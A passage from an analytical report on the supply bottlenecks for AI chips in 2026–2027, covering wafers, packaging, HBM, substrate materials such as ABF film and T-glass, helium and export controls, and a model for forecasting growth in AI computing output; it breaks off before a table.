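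With shares this high, AI companies can gain less by outbidding other customers. If they took all the remaining N3 output, their supply would grow by two-thirds from a 60% share, but by only 16% from an 86% share.

By autumn, all three inputs were short. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC was short of 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and CoWoS, and that Amazon had obtained more 3 nm capacity. In October, TSMC said that supply would be even tighter in 2027. It had sent teams to check data centre construction and power supply in the United States and found that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for these limits and customers' finances, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. TSMC expects its second Arizona fab to start production in the third quarter of 2027 and another 3 nm fab in Tainan to start in the first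 half of 2028, so the 3 nm shortage will ease little before then.

CoWoS packaging may stay tight even when it is not the main limit on AI computing power, because TSMC has little reason to build more packaging lines than its wafer supply can fill. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a TrendForce estimate that the CoWoS shortfall would shrink from about 20% in early 2026 to 10% by the end of the year. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's C.C. Wei still called capacity "extremely tight" in July. Both can be true, because a 10% shortfall still leaves some customers without capacity.

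Packaging capacity is easier to expand than fab capacity. The machines take seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). Customers can also use Intel's packaging method, EMIB, or specialist firms such as Amkor, which packaged some of NVIDIA's H200s. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them and other companies the remaining 3.7 million or so. If TSMC's capacity averages 165,000 wafers a month that year, TSMC will need to get about 11 accelerators from each wafer, which is feasible with packages of the current size.

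Memory is harder to expand. SK Hynix said in October that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and it expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*; 董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). SK Hynix benefits when customers expect a long shortage, but they are already paying prices high enough to give it an 80% operating margin.

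Qualification can delay a memory supplier, but it does not explain why the total supply of HBM is too small. A memory maker can sell HBM for Rubin only if NVIDIA has approved it, and approval decides which supplier gets the orders. Cortex Advisory argues that this is the real limit, but the shortage continued after NVIDIA approved all three HBM4 suppliers in June.

### Moving capacity from phones and computers

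Phones are the most obvious source of extra N3 wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone makers would use 437,000 of them in 2026. Shifting 5% of these, or about 22,000 wafers, to AI chips would make about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7 chips. Shifting 25% would make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUs.

The larger estimate amounts to only about six Rubins per wafer, although a wafer holds dozens of large dies. This is probably because each Rubin also needs a share of the processors and networking chips in its rack, which are made on N3 too.

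These GPUs would also need packaging and memory. Each Rubin uses 288 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks, so 100,000 of them need 800,000 stacks, or 28.8 million gigabytes. If HBM4 takes four times the wafer area of ordinary memory per gigabyte, making those stacks displaces about 115 million gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for almost ten million phones with 12 gigabytes each.

Memory makers can move capacity too. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in shipments of phones, computers and other consumer electronics would free 7% of all DRAM, equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand in bits. But HBM needs three to four times the wafer area per bit, so the freed capacity would make only 20–27% of the year's HBM demand. Chiam and colleagues thought a decline of 10–15% was more likely, and that memory makers had already planned for it.

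AI servers need ordinary memory as well as HBM. Each processor in a Rubin rack has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times as much as in the previous generation. If memory makers move too much capacity to HBM, they leave AI companies short of ordinary memory.

Much of the shift has already happened. The chairman of the memory company Adata expects HBM and AI servers to take about 70% of DRAM capacity in 2027 (鲍, *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份*). Phones accounted for only 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Many of the newest phone chips are moving to 2 nm, which frees N3 capacity but uses 2 nm wafers that later accelerators will need.

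### How expensive ordinary memory discouraged HBM

A memory maker can use a wafer for HBM or for ordinary DRAM, so it compares the revenue from each. In an invented example, a wafer yields either 3,000 gigabytes of ordinary memory at $3 per gigabyte or 1,000 gigabytes of HBM at $15. Before the extra cost of stacking, the wafer brings in $9,000 as ordinary memory and $15,000 as HBM. If the price of ordinary memory doubles while an annual contract fixes the price of HBM, ordinary memory brings in $18,000 and becomes the better choice. If the next generation of HBM yields only 750 gigabytes per wafer, its price has to reach $24 per gigabyte to match that revenue.

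Something similar happened in early 2026, after AI servers and HBM production had made ordinary memory scarce. The price of ordinary memory rose so much that its profit margin approached or even passed that of HBM under existing contracts. Chiam and colleagues concluded that customers would have to offer more for additional HBM, probably in the negotiations for 2027.

*HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) reported in July that HBM prices could more than double in 2027. In the invented example, doubling the price to $30 would bring in $22,500 per wafer and make HBM the better choice again. SK Hynix said in October that it had settled its HBM prices and volumes for 2027. Higher prices may lead memory makers to use more wafers for HBM, but they cannot add cleanroom space in time, so the extra HBM would leave less ordinary memory for other buyers.

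### How to tell which input is scarce

Companies seldom publish how many dies, memory stacks and packaging slots they have, so outsiders have to judge from how buyers and sellers behave.

In a shortage, suppliers decide how much each buyer gets. Han (2026), in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, reported in August that memory makers had already allocated much of their 2027 supply. Buyers typically received 60–70% of what they wanted, according to 鲍. Such percentages can overstate a shortage because buyers may ask for more than they need.

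**Contract length and prepayment.** A buyer who signs for several years and pays a deposit gives better evidence of demand than one who only asks for more. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements usually run for five years and include deposits. The company says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes orders it is still negotiating. Long contracts mainly reflect the shortages buyers fear in the future, which may not be what limits production today.

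If finished logic dies pile up while they wait for packaging, logic is not the bottleneck. But a large stock can also be a sign of scarcity, because companies hoard parts they fear running out of. NVIDIA held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that about half of the raw materials meant for GPUs was HBM, which was scarce at the time. The type of component also matters, since in mid-2025 stocks built up in the older version of CoWoS while the version for Blackwell remained short.

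**Relative prices.** The price of the scarcest input usually rises fastest. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, HBM prices could more than double in 2027, while TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by 20%. This suggests that memory is scarcer than packaging, though HBM4 also costs more to make than earlier HBM. TSMC's prices may understate a shortage because the company also manages demand by choosing which customers to serve first.

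**Changes in design.** Some customers plan to replace twelve-layer HBM4 with eight-layer HBM4E. SK Hynix says they want to build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. An accelerator with eight of the shorter stacks would need 64 memory dies instead of 96, so the same number of dies would supply 50% more accelerators. If each new die holds four gigabytes instead of three, the accelerator loses only 11% of its memory. The saving in wafer area is smaller if the new dies are larger. Shorter stacks should also yield better.

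These signs suggest that memory was the tightest input in late 2026, but the bottleneck can differ between companies. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported in December that Broadcom needed more wafers and that optical components, circuit boards and packaging were also limiting it.

Such differences reduce total output. Suppose two companies hold the world's entire supply of logic and memory, enough of each for ten million accelerators. One has logic for six million and memory for four million, and the other has the reverse. Each can finish only four million, so together they make eight million unless they trade spare parts. A forecast based on world totals would overestimate their output by a quarter.

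## Securing the materials

Almost every advanced accelerator sits on a substrate containing an insulating film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company better known for food seasoning. Ajinomoto's electronic materials business, which centres on this film, had sales of ¥100.7 billion (about $660 million) in the year to March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026). NVIDIA's data centre revenue in a single quarter was about 160 times that annual figure.

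A shortage of a cheap material can stop production because nothing else in the package can replace it. Suppose an accelerator sells for $30,000 and contains $20 worth of film. If the price of the film triples, the accelerator costs $40 more to make, which hardly matters. But if a company that planned to make a million accelerators gets 10% less film than it needs, it makes 100,000 fewer and loses $3 billion in sales because it is missing $2 million worth of film.

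Buyers would pay ten times the normal price to avoid that loss, and a higher price often ends a shortage. It doesn't when the material has no substitute, no other supplier can produce more and a new supplier needs a long time to qualify. These conditions often occur together. Few companies will spend years on a product that chipmakers may never approve when the market is worth only a few hundred million dollars a year.

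Chipmakers have good reason to be slow to approve new suppliers. In early 2019, TSMC had to scrap wafers after using a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines expose. It expected to lose about $550 million of revenue that quarter. The batch came from an established supplier, and an untested one carries more risk.

### Ranking materials by lost production

Four figures give a rough measure of the harm a supply cut-off would do: one source's share of supply, buyers' stocks, the time to qualify another source and the time to add capacity.

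Suppose a cut-off removes a share s of supply, and buyers need T weeks to replace it. In that time, factories need T weeks' worth of the material. Other suppliers still deliver (1 − s) × T, and stocks provide another S weeks' worth. What remains is lost production:

lost weeks of production = s × T − S

If the result is negative, stocks cover the whole gap. T is the time needed to qualify other suppliers if they have spare output. If they have none, T is the longer of that time and the time needed to build new capacity.

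The table applies the formula to eight materials. The shares are approximate published estimates. Companies rarely disclose their inventories or qualification times, so most of the figures in weeks are assumptions.

| Material | Main source and share | Stock (weeks) | Time to qualify (weeks) | Time to add capacity (weeks) | Weeks lost if others have spare output | Weeks lost if they have none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
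| Ajinomoto's film | Ajinomoto, 95% | 8 | 78 | 208 | 66 | 190 |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo, 90% | 8 | 52 | 90 | 39 | 73 |
| EUV photoresist | Japan, 90% | 12 | 52 | 104 | 35 | 82 |
| High-purity quartz | Spruce Pine, US, 80% | 26 | 52 | 104 | 16 | 57 |
| Gallium | China, 98% | 13 | 26 | 104 | 12 | 89 |
| Refined rare earths | China, 90% | 13 | 26 | 156 | 10 | 127 |
| Neon | Ukraine, 50% before 2022 | 10 | 13 | 78 | 0 | 29 |
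| Helium | Qatar, 30% | 20 | 8 | 156 | 0 | 27 |

The film ranks worst in both columns, and neon and helium rank best. Several producers make each of the two gases to a standard purity, so a chipmaker can switch producers fairly quickly. Even if qualification took twice as long as assumed, helium users would lose nothing and neon users would lose about three weeks.

The middle of the ranking is less certain. Gallium and rare earths look dangerous when no other supplier has spare output, but a fab can run for a long time on a small amount of either. The formula also leaves out how likely a cut-off is, and it describes only a sudden loss of supply. The worst shortage of 2026, in substrates, came from growing demand instead.

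### What film and glass do in a substrate

The connections on a chip are too fine for an ordinary circuit board, so the substrate spreads them out over a larger area. Its core is a stiff sheet of glass cloth and resin. Manufacturers press Ajinomoto Build-up Film, or ABF, onto both sides, drill tiny holes in it with a laser, add copper wiring and repeat until they have enough layers. The film insulates each layer of wiring from the next.

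The glass cloth helps keep the substrate flat when it heats up. Every material in the package grows by:

expansion = expansion coefficient × length × rise in temperature

Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree of warming. Advanced substrates use a special cloth called T-glass, which expands by 2.8 parts per million, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026). Ordinary E-glass expands by about 5.5. If the temperature rises by 200 degrees, 100 millimetres of silicon grows by 52 micrometres. The same length of T-glass grows by 4 micrometres more than the silicon, and E-glass by 58 more. These differences double if the package is twice as wide.

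Real substrates expand more than this because they also contain resin and copper. The Japanese company Nittobo, which makes about 90% of the world's T-glass, plans a version with an expansion coefficient of 2.0 as early as 2028. That is lower than silicon's coefficient and would help offset the expansion of the resin and copper.

### Why larger packages use so much more

The amount of film in a substrate depends on its area and its number of layers, plus the film lost in faulty substrates:

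film per good substrate = area × layers ÷ yield

For example, a substrate of 100 by 100 millimetres with 20 layers needs about ten times as much film as one of 45 by 45 millimetres with ten layers. Counterpoint Research similarly estimates that an advanced AI chip uses roughly ten times as much ABF as a PC chip. If the yield is 90% for the small substrate and only 70% for the large one, the ratio rises to almost 13. Counterpoint Research expects some substrates to exceed 40 layers, which would raise the ratio further.

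Manufacturers make substrates on large panels and then cut them out. *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips* (Song, 2026) cites a Meritz Securities estimate that a 515 by 515 millimetre panel yields 270 substrates of 830 square millimetres, but only 20 of 10,000 square millimetres. The larger substrate has 12 times the area, but the number per panel falls by a factor of 13.5 because large squares leave more unused space at the edges.

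The substrates for NVIDIA's Feynman chips, due in 2028, may be three to five times as large as those in 2026 products. Demand for substrates could therefore grow even if AI server sales fell short of forecasts.

### Who makes the film and glass, and how fast they are expanding

Ajinomoto has held more than 95% of the ABF market for years. TrendForce reported that in 2025 the company planned to spend at least ¥25 billion (about $166 million) to raise capacity 50% by 2030. It has also bought land in Gifu Prefecture for a third film plant, where construction will start in 2028 and production in 2032.

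Glass capacity is growing faster. Nittobo expects to triple its T-glass capacity between March 2026 and March 2029, or about 44% growth a year. Ajinomoto's 50% increase over five years is about 8% a year. But Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said in August that even threefold growth "will not be enough", according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*.

T-glass is hard to make. Nittobo melts the raw material at 1,600–1,700 °C, spins it into yarn and weaves the yarn into very thin cloth. Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* reports that Taiwan Glass, Grace Fabric and several Chinese companies have tried to make comparable cloth but still have low yields. To produce more cloth, Nittobo has turned to a competitor, Nanya Plastics, to weave some of its yarn. Nanya should weave about 20% of Nittobo's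 cloth by 2027.

The companies that turn these materials into substrates are expanding too. Japan's Ibiden plans to invest about ¥500 billion ($3.3 billion) between fiscal 2026 and 2028, with new lines starting up in stages from fiscal 2027, according to Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Capital Investment for High-Performance IC Package Substrates* (2026). Samsung Electro-Mechanics plans to spend another $1.2 billion in Vietnam. Both need more film and glass to supply their new lines.

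### The substrate shortage of 2026

T-glass has been scarce since the end of 2024, according to DIGITIMES's *T-Glass shortage chokes CoWoS substrate supply, Nittobo delays ramp-up*. In November 2025, Taiwanese substrate makers expected to get 10–20% less of it than they would need in 2026, DIGITIMES reported. Delivery times for copper-clad laminate, the sheet material that contains the glass, rose from 8–10 weeks to more than 20.

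By mid-2026, finished substrates were also in short supply. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage* that the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES expected the pressure to last through 2028. By August, NVIDIA, AMD and the largest cloud companies had secured capacity through 2028 and were pressing suppliers to plan more capacity for 2029 and 2030, according to Wang (2026) in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills*.

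Whether the film itself is scarce is less clear. Song reports that Ajinomoto's lines were practically full in the second quarter and that the company had begun prioritizing AI and other advanced products. Taiwanese substrate makers confirmed that Ajinomoto had told them it would raise prices 30% from the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%*.

But Ajinomoto's chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, said in June that existing capacity would meet demand until 2030, according to DIGITIMES's *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價* (2026). Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material* reports that he could also open the Gifu plant earlier if customers needed it, and that he was reluctant to raise prices just because other materials had become more expensive.

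Nakamura has an interest in reassuring customers, who might otherwise help a rival. But Ajinomoto seems to have room to expand. Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026), an automated summary, notes that the company can raise output by moving from one shift to several. A second shift could nearly double a line's output without new machines, if contractors could keep up with the steps Ajinomoto outsources. A film shortage could therefore end much sooner than 2032.

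The price rise is a small burden for chip companies. Digital Citizen's *Ajinomoto may raise ABF film prices as AI server demand tightens supply* estimates that a 30% increase in the price of film adds 3–6% to the price of a substrate, which implies that film makes up 10–20% of the substrate's cost. Digital Citizen is not a specialist source, but even if the true share were twice as high, chip companies would pay the increase rather than go without film.

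### Whether glass or machines limit substrates

In September, DIGITIMES's research arm concluded that the substrate bottleneck was moving from materials to equipment (Wu, 2026, *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*). This is plausible because advanced substrates take so much machine time. By Song's figures, a panel yields 13.5 times as many small substrates as large ones. If each large substrate also has twice as many layers, it needs 27 times as much time in the presses. The presses also have few suppliers. According to DIGITIMES, Eternal Precision Mechanics has 95% of the market for the vacuum presses that apply ABF.

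Most of the evidence on glass, however, suggests that supply will remain short until at least mid-2027. Bilal Hachemi, an analyst at Yole Group, told Tom's Hardware that supply would not match demand before the second half of 2027. TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) also gives mid-2027 as the earliest date for relief. Evertiq's *PCB material shortages intensify as AI infrastructure absorbs laminate capacity* (2026) forecasts no significant easing for glass fabrics before 2028, though it covers the grades used in circuit boards rather than T-glass.

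Hayashi's warning that tripling capacity will not be enough could be a seller's way of encouraging orders. But Nittobo also said it planned no further price rises, so it does not appear to be using the shortage to charge more.

Glass probably remains the tighter limit until Nittobo's new furnaces start supplying the market in mid-2027. After that, machines could become the limit. A substrate maker that waits for the glass before it orders presses would then have to wait for the presses too.

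### Other materials that chipmaking depends on

Japanese companies such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical make about 90% of the most advanced **photoresists**. Chipmakers can't switch quickly from one to another because they tune each to a particular layer of the chip, and they can't stockpile much because photoresist spoils within months.

Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles made of **high-purity quartz**, because impurities in the crucible would get into the silicon crystal. Mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, supply most of the world's high-purity quartz.

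Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of DUV lithography machines. EUV machines do not need it, but even the newest chips have many layers made with DUV. Neon comes from the air, and for decades steelworks in Russia and Ukraine captured it as a by-product.

Helium carries heat away from wafers during processing. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), Penn State physicist Moses Chan said that neon could also do this but might cost 10,000 times as much. Producers separate helium from natural gas, mainly in the United States, Qatar and Russia.

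Gallium is used in some of the power chips that supply accelerators with electricity and some of the lasers that connect them, but not in their processor or memory dies. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, are used in the strong magnets in the motors of chipmaking machines. Cerium oxide, a rare-earth compound, is used to polish wafers. A shortage of magnets would delay new machines long before it stopped a working fab.

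*Beyond GPUs* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that AI-driven shortages had spread to industrial gases and to valves and ceramic parts for chipmaking tools. Qnity, an electronic materials company that was formerly part of DuPont, says its customers now order up to six months ahead (Wang, 2026, *AI chip complexity stretches electronic materials order windows to six months*).

### Scarce in the ground or scarce in refining

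Most of these materials are scarce because few companies process them. Gallium is more common in the Earth's crust than lead, but it is so thinly spread that companies recover it mainly as a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina for aluminium. China has most of the refineries that do this, and its low prices have discouraged others. Cerium, a rare earth, is about as common as copper, but rare earths are hard to separate because they are chemically so similar, and China does about 90% of this work. ABF and T-glass are made from ordinary raw materials and are scarce only because few companies know how to make them well.

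Geology limits the supply of high-purity quartz and helium. Very few known deposits contain quartz as pure as Spruce Pine's. Helium forms slowly underground, and recovering it once it escapes into the air is extremely expensive. However, the helium shortage of 2026 was caused by damaged processing plants and a closed shipping route, not by depleted gas fields.

Investment can relieve a shortage of processing capacity within a few years, as long as the new plants can stay in business when prices fall. If the shortage is geological, new plants only use up the deposits faster, so recycling and lower consumption matter more.

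### What past cut-offs did to chip production

In July 2019, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: EUV photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (for etching and cleaning wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (for displays). A licence could take up to 90 days. Japanese companies dominated all three markets, but neither Samsung nor SK Hynix had to stop production. They used their stocks and found other sources, including photoresist from Belgium, while Korean companies began making more hydrogen fluoride themselves. The controls never became a full embargo, because Japan kept approving some shipments. Japan ended them in 2023.

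Two Ukrainian companies that made about half of the world's chip-grade neon stopped work after Russia's invasion in 2022. Prices rose several-fold, but no large chipmaker reported lost production. Many had already increased their stocks or cut their gas use in response to a price rise in 2014. South Korea responded to the 2022 shortage by finding more suppliers and producing neon at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two week clock*.

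The Spruce Pine quartz mines closed in September 2024 when Hurricane Helene flooded the area. They began to reopen within weeks, and chip production did not noticeably fall. Quartz is several production steps away from a finished chip, and the makers of crucibles, silicon crystals and wafers each had some stock. A year-long closure would have strained those stocks much more.

The helium disruption of 2026 has lasted longer. Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex went largely offline in early March after Iranian strikes, removing an estimated 27–30% of world helium supply, according to TrendForce's *Asia Chipmakers Move to Tackle Helium Strain as Intel Gains Relative Buffer* (2026). The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also stopped shipments. Asian chipmakers looked very exposed. Taiwan had bought nearly 88% of its rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao's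 *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026). South Korea had bought 64.7% of its helium there.

Ten weeks later, chip sales and production still showed no measurable effect, according to Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, expected the disruption to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of the year. In November, about 30% of supply was still missing, but Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plant closures.

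Recycling helped helium supplies last longer. Hutcheson reports that TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses. If a fab recovers 85%, a tank that would otherwise last six weeks lasts 40, because only 15% of each week's use comes from the tank.

Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking* cites a consultant who said that chipmakers can store about six weeks' worth of helium, but Firstpost reported that suppliers put Samsung's and SK Hynix's stocks at four to six months. Liquid helium evaporates from its shipping containers after about 45 days, according to Noon Post, so the longer estimate may include compressed gas or helium that suppliers hold for these companies.

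Stocks alone could not have lasted until November, eight months after the cut-off began. Chipmakers also found new suppliers. By July, the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026).

Helium is also cheap relative to a chip, so chipmakers could outbid many other users, as AI companies could for logic wafers in 2025. Outbidding other users works less well for ABF and T-glass, because most of the best T-glass already goes to AI and other advanced chips.

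None of these four cut-offs is known to have reduced chip production substantially. This is good evidence that chipmakers can handle the sudden loss of a gas or a temporary mine closure, but weaker evidence that they could handle a long loss of ABF or photoresist. The harm also depends on demand. Memory makers were in a slump during parts of the 2019 and 2022 disruptions, so losing a few wafers would have cost them less then than in 2026.

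### Export measures in 2026

Governments made the helium shortage worse by restricting exports. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April to protect its domestic supply (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). China imposed a temporary export ban on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*).

In October the United States added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal finance available to producers. It had sold its helium reserve in 2024. New supply elsewhere is uncertain. The Deep Dive's *Qatar Shutdown Threatens A Third Of Global Helium Supply* reports that the next big project, due in 2027, is also at Ras Laffan.

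A dispute between China and Japan affects several other materials. Relations worsened in November 2025, when Japan's prime minister suggested that its military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical*, confirm two Chinese measures:

- China controls exports to Japanese companies of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.
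- Since 8 September, companies that import dichlorosilane from Japan have had to pay deposits of up to 99.2%. Chipmakers use this gas to deposit thin films, and Japan is the leading producer of the purest grades. The measure is provisional while China investigates whether Japanese companies sold the gas too cheaply.

The deposits restrict imports, so chipmakers in China bear the immediate cost. The deposits may help Chinese producers of the gas, but only if those producers can reach the required purity.

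China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, and its restrictions on rare earth exports became part of the dispute with Japan in 2026. Licensing can delay shipments without stopping them, and it lets the government decide which customers receive the material.

Ajinomoto's reported cut is less certain. *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, 2026) reported in August that the company had told customers in mainland China to expect 30% less film. The evidence is reports of private notices to customers, not a public order by the Japanese government. James places the cut after China's rare earth curbs, but the timing does not prove retaliation. Ajinomoto was reportedly favouring advanced products at the time, and a supplier with full production lines might cut deliveries to some customers for purely commercial reasons.

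If the report is correct, the effect on China could be large, because China makes less than 5% of the ABF-type film it needs. If Ajinomoto supplied the other 95%, a 30% cut would leave Chinese substrate makers with about 72% of their previous supply until they qualified domestic film. The rest of the world would have slightly more film than before.

### What a buyer can do

An AI company worried about the supply of a material has five main options. The delays in the table are rough estimates, and the time to qualify a substitute varies most.

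| Choice | Main cost | Delay before it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | The material, storage and tied-up money | None, if bought before the shortage | Some materials spoil or evaporate |
| Prepay | A deposit and less freedom to change plans | None for existing output, years for new output | May only take supply from another buyer |
| Finance a supplier's line | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | One and a half to four years | The line may open after demand has fallen |
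| Qualify a substitute | Engineers, test wafers and regular orders | Six months to two years | The second source may have no spare output |
| Redesign | New engineering work and tests | Two to three years | The new design may need another scarce material |

Most materials that last are cheap to stockpile. In the earlier example, a three-month supply of film for a company that makes a million accelerators a year costs $5 million. Storage and interest add 10% a year, or $500,000. But a company can only build a stockpile while there is material to spare. If every buyer tries to stockpile during a shortage, the shortage gets worse.

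Prepayment is already common. TrendForce reports that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium glass cloth for 2026, and Apple reportedly sent executives to Japan to negotiate for some. A deposit gives the buyer priority, but it increases the supply of glass only if the supplier uses the money to expand.

Financing a production line adds supply, and materials plants are cheap compared with fabs or the memory lines that some buyers have offered to finance. Nittobo has committed ¥80 billion, or about $550 million, to expand its production of semiconductor materials in Japan and Taiwan. This is about half a percent of NVIDIA's data centre revenue for one quarter. At that price, an AI company could pay for a plant that it might never fully need. But it would also need Nittobo's cooperation, because money alone does not provide the knowledge to run the furnaces.

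Qualifying a second supplier is insurance. If it costs $20 million and would prevent a $3 billion loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above about 0.7%. The buyer also has to keep ordering from the second supplier, usually at a higher price, so that the supplier stays in business and its product stays approved. For T-glass, having a second supplier depends on the new suppliers improving their yields.

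Redesign can remove the need for a scarce material. Several companies are developing substrates with a core of solid glass instead of cloth and resin. SEMI's *Glass Core Substrate Market and Development Trends* (2026) lists better flatness and stability among their advantages and puts the potential market at $13 billion by 2040, a date that suggests adoption will start slowly. Glass-core substrates could reduce demand for T-glass, but they would still need insulating layers between the wiring. Manufacturers would also have to learn how to drill and handle large sheets of glass without cracking them.

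## Forecasting how fast computing power can grow

The combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Extending either trend to 2030 would be a mistake, because part of the growth came from diverting wafers from other products to AI chips, and the supply of wafers left to divert is running out.

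### Three sources of growth

A forecaster can split growth in AI computing output into three factors:

growth in output = growth in wafer capacity × growth in AI's share of wafers × growth in computing power per wafer

Suppose wafer capacity grows 14% a year, AI's share of wafers doubles each year, and each wafer provides 35% more computing power than a year earlier. The AI computing power produced each year then grows by a factor of 1.14 × 2 × 1.35, or about 3.1. Once AI's share can rise no further, the growth factor falls to about 1.5, even if wafer capacity and computing power per wafer keep growing at the same rates.

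Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) uses a historical trend of 35% annual growth in speed per unit of chip area, and checks it against NVIDIA's chips. Dean expected Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 of 2022 with 2.4 times as much silicon. That is 2.5 times the speed per unit of area in three years, or growth of about 35% a year. The growth rate depends on what one measures. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6 times.

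AI's share of wafers can double only a few times:

years of growth left = log(highest possible share ÷ current share) ÷ log(yearly growth in share)

Dean puts accelerators at no more than 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm output in 2023, and Epoch estimates their share of advanced logic in 2025 at 10–12%. The two measures differ slightly, but they suggest that the share roughly doubled each year. At that rate, a share of 12% would reach 100% in about three years, and a share of 60% would reach it in about nine months.

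A forecaster who looks only at the total would miss this. In the example, extending growth of 3.1 times a year for four years gives a 90-fold increase. But if AI's share starts at 25%, it reaches 100% after two years, growth then slows, and the four-year increase is only 22-fold.

Recent figures for TSMC's 3 nm family show the same slowdown ahead. 정 (2026), in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, reports that capacity will rise from 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027. This is much faster than 14% a year, though some of the increase comes from converting 5 nm machines, which reduces 5 nm output. If capacity then stays at 210,000 through the end of 2027, average capacity that year will be about a third higher than in 2026. If AI's share also rises from just under 60% to 86%, as Chiam and colleagues expect, AI output on these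 lines would grow 1.33 × 1.43 × 1.35, or about 2.6 times. In 2028, even a rise in AI's share to 100% would add only 16%, so with 14% more capacity, AI output would grow about 1.8 times. After that, it would grow about 1.5 times a year.

A forecaster has to repeat the calculation for memory and packaging, where AI companies already took around 90% of the supply in 2025. Dean expected packaging and memory capacity to double each year, but reduced this to 1.65 times a year because newer chips are harder to make. After 2027, he expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25 times a year. His total for the end of 2025, equivalent to 18 million H100s, was close to Epoch's later estimate of about 20 million sold. But he thought wafers were very unlikely to be the bottleneck before 2028, whereas TSMC ran short of 3 nm wafers in 2026.

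Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also predicts that growth in computing power will slow, from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because of EUV machines. It and Dean's forecast both build on the same group's work, so it adds little independent support.

A slow-growing input does not limit computing power while it has spare capacity. A teaching calculator from Stanford takes the lowest growth rate among chips, memory, energy and networking as the growth rate of computing power, which works only if no input has spare capacity. Suppose the electricity supply can run 20 million accelerators and grows 15% a year, while the chip supply is enough for 10 million and grows 45% a year. Chips limit computing power for the first three years, then electricity does.

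### How delays slow the response to demand

New factory capacity adds to the stock of installed chips only after a delay of L years:

stock this year = (1 − retirement rate) × stock last year + output this year

output this year = what the capacity ordered at least L years ago can make

Suppose operators have 20 million accelerators and retire 10% of them each year, while factories make 8 million a year. Demand then jumps, and suppliers immediately order enough capacity to double output. The table shows how many accelerators operators would have, in millions, if the new capacity takes one year or three years to start producing.

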